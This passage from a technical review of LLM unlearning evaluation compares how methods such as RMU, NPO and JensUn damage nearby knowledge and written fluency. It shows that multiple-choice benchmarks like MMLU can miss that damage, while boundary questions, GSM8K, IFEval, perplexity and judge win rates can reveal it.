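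Ko and colleagues also tried adding questions the model had failed to the retain set and unlearning again from the original model. The new retain set had 600 latent questions, 100 adjacent questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after one round, but rose to 65.2% after the second and was 27.6% after the third. Each new search found other latent questions, and 87% to 95% of the replies to them got the lowest score. Even on the 600 latent questions in the retain set, the mean score rose only from 1.1 to 2.2.

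### Multiple-choice questions near the forgotten subject

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) tested nearby knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which removes the difference in format. They extended WMDP, a benchmark of questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Their version, WMDP++, adds 100 harmless "boundary" questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous questions into 25 categories per subject and wrote four boundary questions for each category.

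The table shows percentage accuracy before and after unlearning for five of the study's 20 combinations of model, method and subject. The ELM method trains a model to respond as if it knew little about the subject.

| Model and method | Subject | Hazardous questions | All of MMLU | MMLU questions on related subjects | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | Biology | 65.9 → 31.7 | 58.7 → 57.6 | 72.0 → 69.2 | 98 → 47 |
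| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | Biology | 65.9 → 45.6 | 58.7 → 47.4 | 72.0 → 60.1 | 98 → 67 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | Biology | 69.1 → 25.0 | 60.1 → 40.2 | 74.7 → 37.9 | 100 → 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | Cybersecurity | 44.4 → 30.2 | 60.1 → 53.9 | 55.5 → 51.5 | 97 → 38 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | Cybersecurity | 44.4 → 36.2 | 60.1 → 49.0 | 55.5 → 42.5 | 97 → 77 |

The first row is for the published RMU model that Ko and colleagues also tested. The model lost 51 points on the boundary questions, about 70% of its margin above chance, but only 1.1 points on MMLU. Even on MMLU's school and college biology questions, it lost less than 3 points. So the damage shows up in multiple-choice answers if the questions are close enough to the forgotten subject.

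Some methods also rank in the opposite order on MMLU and on nearby knowledge. On Zephyr, SimNPO scored 10 points lower than RMU on MMLU but 20 points higher on the boundary questions. Part of SimNPO's advantage probably comes from weaker unlearning, since the SimNPO model still answered 45.6% of the hazardous questions correctly.

MMLU scores do sometimes show the damage, as with Llama-3-8B, where RMU's effect was severe on every measure. Diamant and colleagues also tuned the models they trained themselves to balance forgetting against MMLU accuracy, which favours MMLU scores over scores on the boundary questions.

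The boundary questions have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The prompt asked for PhD-level questions, yet the original Zephyr got 98% of the biology set right, compared with 72% of MMLU's school and college biology questions. The wrong options may be too easy to rule out. With 100 questions, the standard error at 47% accuracy is about 5 points, far too small to explain the drop from 98%.

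Low zero-shot accuracy also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. After ELM, Zephyr got 28% of the biology boundary questions right, but 93% when the prompt included other boundary questions with their answers. The same kind of prompt lowered the RMU model's score from 47% to 25%.

### Why general questions miss the damage

A benchmark can detect local damage only through the questions that fall in the damaged area. Suppose a share $s$ of its questions are close to the forget set. If accuracy falls by $d_{\text{near}}$ on those questions and by $d_{\text{far}}$ on the rest, the total drop is

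$$\Delta=s\,d_{\text{near}}+(1-s)\,d_{\text{far}}$$

For the published RMU model, $d_{\text{near}}$ is about 51 points. If nothing else changed, MMLU's 1.1-point drop could be explained by about 2% of its questions being that close to the forget set. If 1% of ARC-Easy questions were that close, its score would fall by 0.5 points, less than half the unpaired standard error, and an eight-task average would fall by 0.06 points. Adding more general questions would reduce the standard error but leave $s$, and therefore the drop, just as small.

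The same formula explains why ARC-Easy can detect broad damage. When damage is broad, $d_{\text{far}}$ is also large, so almost every question contributes to the drop. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured both terms by unlearning sets of 50 Wikipedia passages from Llama-3.1-8B. With gradient ascent, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same subject and 2.9 points on unrelated subjects. General questions can detect such widespread damage nearly as well as related ones.

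Gradient ascent doesn't always spread damage so evenly. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught a model recent facts in ten languages, then had it forget some of them in one language. For each forgotten topic, they also tested a similar one that the model should keep, such as the closing ceremony of the 2024 Olympics when it had to forget the opening ceremony. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual multiple-choice reading test, only from 80.9% to 78.7%, but the share of exactly correct answers about the similar topics, in the language used for unlearning, fell from 79.0% to 2.9%. The model had to write those answers rather than choose from a list, which may account for some of the gap. In most of their other experiments, Belebele scores fell clearly.

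In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage from unlearning changes with distance from the target topic. They generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles and ordered them by similarity to WMDP's biology topics. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other flu viruses, those a few hundred places further down cover subjects such as herd immunity, and those beyond the 500th are mostly unrelated. All eight unlearning methods they tested lowered accuracy most near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the subjects became less related, while GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same unlearned models on MMLU had shown only minimal losses.

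### Close in wording as well as subject

A question may be close to the forget set in style as well as subject. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less on the most closely related articles than on the WMDP questions, but accuracy on Diamant's boundary questions often fell nearly to chance. One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 wrote Diamant's questions with instructions to imitate the style and technical depth of the WMDP questions, while Rinberg's questions came from Wikipedia facts. If a model learns to fail on text that looks like the forget set, a harmless question in the same style could trigger that failure.

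Another way to define closeness is by the distance between examples in the model's internal representations. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared the representations of retain-set examples with those of the forget set. Answers to the retain-set examples closest to the forget set changed most after unlearning.

Unlearning can damage a model's replies to harmless questions that share only a single word with the forgotten topic. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* had models forget the Challenger disaster, then asked ten harmless questions that used the word "Challenger" in other ways. GradDiff produced repetitive or incoherent replies. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but two of its replies brought up the disaster unprompted. Models unlearned with two newer methods, JensUn++ and PDU, answered all ten fluently, so this kind of damage is not inevitable, though ten questions are too few to estimate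 how common it is.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shared wording on models that take images as well as text. The researchers extracted general patterns from harmful answers, such as a numbered list of steps or the phrase "fill A with B", and used them to build 800 prompts about harmless topics such as baking. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 10.

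After RMU, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, rose from 23.8 to 25.3. Its score on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, barely changed, from 84.7 to 84.5. But its mean grade on the 800 prompts fell from 7.2 to 1.5. A third benchmark, VizWiz, which uses questions from blind people about their photographs, reflected some of the damage, and the model's score there fell from 39.6 to 31.7.

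You and colleagues call such holes a systematic result of unlearning, but their results are more mixed. NPO reduced all three benchmark scores to zero, so the benchmarks did show the damage. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a method similar to GAKL lowered the grade only from 7.2 to 7.1, but it failed to make the model safer.

They also propose a repair called SPAR, which tries to exclude general language patterns from what the model unlearns. On LLaVA, it eliminated harmful replies and kept the grade at 7.1. On Qwen, the grade also stayed near its original level, but the model gave harmful replies to 80.3% of the harmful prompts, up from 17.0% before unlearning.

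## Choosing an answer versus writing one: twelve methods compared, 2026

The study by Ko and colleagues left open how much the question format mattered. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to the same model and tested abilities unrelated to the forgotten subject, some with multiple-choice questions and some with written answers. Several methods harmed the model's writing far more than its multiple-choice scores. The study first appeared in October 2025, and the revised version is due to appear at a conference in February 2027.

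### Twelve methods and five tests

Each method trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 125 steps to forget biosecurity text, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Fan and colleagues sort the methods into three families.

| Family | What the training does | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Makes forget-set text less probable | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation misalignment | Disrupts the activations that forget-set text produces | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR |
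| Rejection-based | Teaches the model to decline, or to answer like a novice | DPO, IDK+AP, ELM |

NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, RMU+LAT and TAR are versions designed to make the forgotten material harder to recover. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a refusal over its original answer.

The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA. They included none of the six main common-sense benchmarks, so the results are relevant to a common-sense average only because those benchmarks are also multiple choice.

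The written tests were GSM8K and IFEval. In a GSM8K problem, for example, a baker might make six trays of twelve rolls and sell 50, and the model has to work out how many are left. The model writes out its working, and a program compares its final number with the correct answer, 22. IFEval gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words or using no commas. Neither test needs a judge, so scoring takes few resources and anyone can repeat it.

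IFEval checks the form of a reply, so nonsense can pass an instruction to avoid commas if it contains none. GSM8K requires arithmetic as well as fluent writing, so a weak model may score near zero even before unlearning. GSM8K is also an unfair test of NPO+IRM, which trains on GSM8K problems during unlearning.

### NPO and RMU compared

Fan and colleagues report that NPO and similar methods kept about as much multiple-choice ability as RMU but did much worse on the written tests. They plot these results for Llama and give figures for a second model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows percentage accuracy after unlearning.

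| Test | Format | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 72 | 76 |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 51 | 53 |
| GSM8K | Written | 0 | 90 |
| IFEval | Written | 14 | 45 |

MathQA and GSM8K are the best pair to compare because both consist of mathematical word problems. The NPO model came within 2 points of the RMU model on MathQA, where it chose from a list, but it solved almost no problems on GSM8K, where it had to write the solution. Some of its 14% on IFEval may come from instructions that even nonsense can satisfy.

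The Llama results are less clear. In a separate test of storing models with fewer bits, Fan and colleagues report the Llama models' MMLU accuracy at full precision as 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU. That 14-point gap is more than 20 unpaired standard errors, and it leaves NPO with only three fifths of RMU's margin above chance. Fan and colleagues call the two methods' multiple-choice ability "comparable", which doesn't fit those figures. The description may fit TruthfulQA and MathQA better, or the two sets of results may come from different training runs. Either way, a researcher who saw 46% on MMLU would have good reason to suspect serious damage, so the Qwen figures are much better evidence that multiple-choice scores can miss such damage.

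NPO doesn't always ruin a model's writing. Fan and colleagues also ran NPO and RMU on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, which requires short written answers. On the knowledge the models were meant to keep, NPO scored 55.3 and RMU 59.6. Compression to 4 bits reversed the order, with NPO at 48.8 and RMU at 25.8.

Relying on multiple choice can also hide a method's strengths. DPO's GSM8K and IFEval scores stayed close to the original model's, but its MMLU accuracy was not clearly better than that of the divergence-driven methods, so a researcher who looked only at MMLU would have had no reason to prefer it. A method's family doesn't determine how well it does on the written tests either, since TAR builds on RMU but did markedly worse on them.

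To rank the methods, Fan and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the test accuracies within each format. This is the number of tests divided by the sum of $1/A_k$, where $A_k$ is the accuracy on test $k$. A single score near zero pulls this mean close to zero. On the two written tests, the Qwen model unlearned with NPO has an ordinary mean of 7% and a harmonic mean of about 0%, while the one unlearned with RMU has an ordinary mean of 67.5% and a harmonic mean of 60%. The harmonic mean is less useful for multiple choice, because guessing keeps every score well above zero. RMU ranked first for its overall balance of forgetting and retained utility.

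### How the order of the options can survive

Option scoring compares the listed options only with each other, so their ranking can stay the same even when some other token becomes far more probable than any of them.

In an invented example, the right answer to a question is B, and the model's vocabulary has just five tokens, the four option letters and a junk token. The model turns each logit $z_i$ into a probability with the formula

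$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4.6% | 1.7 | 0.003% |
| B | 17 | 93.0% | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| C | 13 | 1.7% | 1.6 | 0.003% |
| D | 12 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 0.003% |
| Junk | 2 | under 0.001% | 12 | 99.99% |

B has the highest logit of the four letters both before and after unlearning, so the question counts as correct both times. But when the unlearned model has to write its own answer, it will almost certainly begin with the junk token. It then has to continue from that token, which makes more junk likely.

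B's lead over A has also shrunk from 3 to 0.3, so a small further change could put A ahead. Over thousands of questions, some answers would flip, and accuracy would drift towards chance after the model had lost its ability to write. An MMLU score of 46% would fit such a model.

Fan and colleagues examined the logits on biosecurity questions. NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters down to similar low values, and the tokens with the highest logits were meaningless. When they asked the NPO model to write an answer to one of these questions, it repeated "@nate". RMU left the logits closer to the original model's but changed how the four letters ranked. The RMU model's written answer consisted of ordinary words unrelated to the question. Both models had picked the same wrong letter, so the multiple-choice result did not show this difference.

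The models were supposed to fail these questions, and NPO aims for low logits on the right answers. This suppression can explain the loss of written ability only if it also spreads to ordinary text. NPO's GSM8K score of zero on Qwen suggests that it does, but measuring the logits on MMLU questions would test this more directly.

The example uses letters, whereas common-sense benchmarks usually score the words of each option. The same reasoning applies, because the program still compares only the listed options. The program also supplies the option's earlier words at every step, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. A model that writes freely can go wrong at any token, and if each token has an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, about 87% of 200-token answers will be ruined.

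Scoring words may still reveal more damage than scoring letters. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to forget facts about famous people, then measured the probability of the right answer in different formats. Gradient ascent lowered it by 49% when the model filled in a blank but by only 20% when it chose a letter. They explain that training had suppressed the words of the answer, such as a birth year, but not the letter that stood for it. Their result concerns knowledge the models were meant to forget, but if unintended damage follows the same pattern, a benchmark that scores words, as HellaSwag and PIQA usually do, would detect it sooner than MMLU scored by letter.

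Option scoring also records a choice for every question, which hides a model's failure to respond. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, counted how often models answered. They used LLMU to make Zephyr-7B forget biology, then tested it on MMLU's biology-related subjects. It got 7.4% of the questions right, far below the 25% that guessing would give. But it was right on 47.2% of the questions it answered, so it answered only about 16% of all the questions.

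### A model that lost its writing first

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) show more directly the order in which abilities fail. They used gradient ascent to make the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-Mini forget ten famous people from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions.

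| Learning rate | MMLU | TruthfulQA | BIG-Bench Hard | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4 | 46.7 | 37.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.00000003 | 63.2 | 44.1 | 34.3 | 15.8 |
| 0.00000007 | 57.2 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.0000001 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the middle learning rate, the model scored zero on both reasoning and factual questions, yet MMLU accuracy had fallen by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of its margin above chance. MMLU fell sharply only at a still higher learning rate. TruthfulQA, which is also multiple choice, had already fallen by half at the middle rate, so the problem does not affect every multiple-choice test equally.

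MMLU does detect some collapses. When Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent on a different forget set and model, MMLU accuracy fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, about the same as guessing. They argue that taking the highest-scoring option as the model's answer favours models that no longer write fluently. They still report MMLU for comparison with earlier work, but advise against using it to measure utility.

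### Perplexity and MT-Bench

Doshi and Stickland tested LLMU and RMU with MMLU, perplexity on web text, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with graded replies. They had two models forget either Wikipedia's biology articles or the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. The table shows perplexity.

| Model | Original | LLMU, biology | LLMU, WMDP | RMU, biology | RMU, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
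| Zephyr-7B | 7.9 | 2.13 billion | 30,300 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.6 | 2,870 | 25.7 | 38.6 | 16.5 |

Perplexity clearly separates the methods on Zephyr, but its size indicates little about how well a model answers questions. Doshi and Stickland selected settings that kept MMLU accuracy above 50% and the MT-Bench score above 5, so even the Zephyr model with a perplexity of 2.13 billion could still converse passably. One possible reason is that they trained it to make Wikipedia prose improbable and then measured perplexity on other prose, while MT-Bench consists of questions in a chat format.

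The Llama model that unlearned WMDP with LLMU had the opposite combination. Its perplexity did not quite double, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 to 5.17. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2%, losing about a third of its margin above chance, so in this case the multiple-choice test was a good indicator of worse writing.

Perplexity takes little compute and doesn't need a judge. But a few terrible predictions can dominate it, as may have happened with GPT-2 Large. If the log-probability of one token in 50 falls by 200 and the other 49 stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and a model can do this reasonably well but still go wrong when continuing its own text.

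MT-Bench measures written replies directly, but it has few questions, and GPT-4 has to grade 160 replies for every model. Dutta and colleagues pointed out that the grading is also noisy. Doshi and Stickland add that the results of both unlearning methods varied considerably between saved versions of the same training run, so even a perfect judge would give different scores depending on when training stopped.

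### Repetitiveness and win rate

A program can detect the simplest kind of broken writing by counting repeated phrases. Singh and colleagues measure repetitiveness by the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences in the model's replies. For sequences of one length, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$$

where $f(g)$ is the share of all sequences that are $g$. A reply that repeats one word has an entropy of zero. A reply with 64 two-word sequences, all different, has a two-word entropy of 6. A higher repetitiveness score therefore means less repetition, despite the name.

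They also have a language model compare the unlearned model's replies with the original's. The judge rates both replies to the same prompt from 1 to 10, and the higher rating wins. With $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $T$ ties for the unlearned model, its win rate is

$$\text{WR}=\frac{W+T/2}{W+L+T}$$

A model with 20 wins, 40 ties and 40 losses has a win rate of 40%. Two equally good models should each have a win rate of about 50%.

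The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after it unlearned the answers to 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials. Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea", using a loss with an upper limit.

| Method | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6 | 637 | 50 |
| DPO | 58.5 | 628 | 42 |
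| JensUn | 57.7 | 625 | 48 |
| SimNPO | 57.7 | 101 | 10 |
| NPO | 57.6 | 447 | 27 |
| GradDiff | 57.5 | 442 | 22 |
| RMU | 49.6 | 618 | 37 |

JensUn and SimNPO had the same MMLU accuracy, but the judge rated JensUn's replies almost as good as the original model's and SimNPO's much worse. RMU had the lowest MMLU accuracy of the six methods, but its win rate was higher than those of SimNPO, NPO and GradDiff.

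*Learning What to Forget* reports the same three measures, and JensUn is the method that fails in its results. Unlearning TOFU's fictional authors with JensUn lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU accuracy from 66.6% to 65.3% and its repetitiveness score from 546 to 236, and the model's win rate was 11%. RMU resulted in the same MMLU accuracy but a win rate of 50.5%.

In the same experiment, NPO and SimNPO had win rates of 48.5% and 50.5%. The researchers had searched widely for good settings for each method, and argue that too little tuning often makes older methods look worse than they are. So the damage to writing that Fan and colleagues found with NPO can be avoided. On the RWKU benchmark, though, NPO's win rate was only 33.5%, even with this tuning. Singh and colleagues got 48% with the same method, benchmark and base model.

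The repetitiveness score takes little compute, and it fell from 708 to 69 when Phi-3-Mini collapsed at the middle learning rate. But it measures variety, so a string of random words would score high. Longer replies also tend to score higher because they have room for more different phrases. When Phi-3-Mini unlearned the famous people with DPO, its repetitiveness score rose to 722, slightly above the original model's, but its win rate was 20%.

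A win rate can reflect wrong or unhelpful answers as well as repetition, but it doesn't measure how much better one answer is than the other. If the original model scores 9 on every prompt and the unlearned model scores 8, the unlearned model's win rate is zero, the same as if it had written only gibberish.

The win rate is also imprecise. Ignoring ties, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points with 300 prompts and 5 points with 100, so JensUn's 48% is indistinguishable from 50%. Singh and colleagues used 300 prompts for their main results and 100 for most others, to limit the cost of the judge. The same NPO model scored 27% with 300 prompts and 20% with 100.

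Noise also makes a win rate above 50% hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues consider 50% ideal, since unlearning shouldn't improve a model. *Learning What to Forget* doesn't penalise higher win rates or gains on MMLU. One method in that study reached a win rate of 60%.

The judge needs testing on the task it performs. Six people checked 360 of the verdicts that Singh and colleagues' judge gave on whether factual answers were correct, and they agreed closely with it. Comparing the overall quality of two replies is more subjective, so that check doesn't establish that the win rates are accurate. *Learning What to Forget* reports final results from single runs, partly because of the cost of judging, so the spread between training runs is unknown.

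Fan and colleagues compared three judges on a different score, the share of written answers to biosecurity questions that imply the correct answer. For the original Llama, this share was 70% and 72% according to two models trained to recognise logical implication, and 62% according to GPT-4o mini. All three judges ranked the twelve methods in the same order, apart from ties. Rankings from a single judge may therefore be fairly reliable even when scores from different judges are not comparable.
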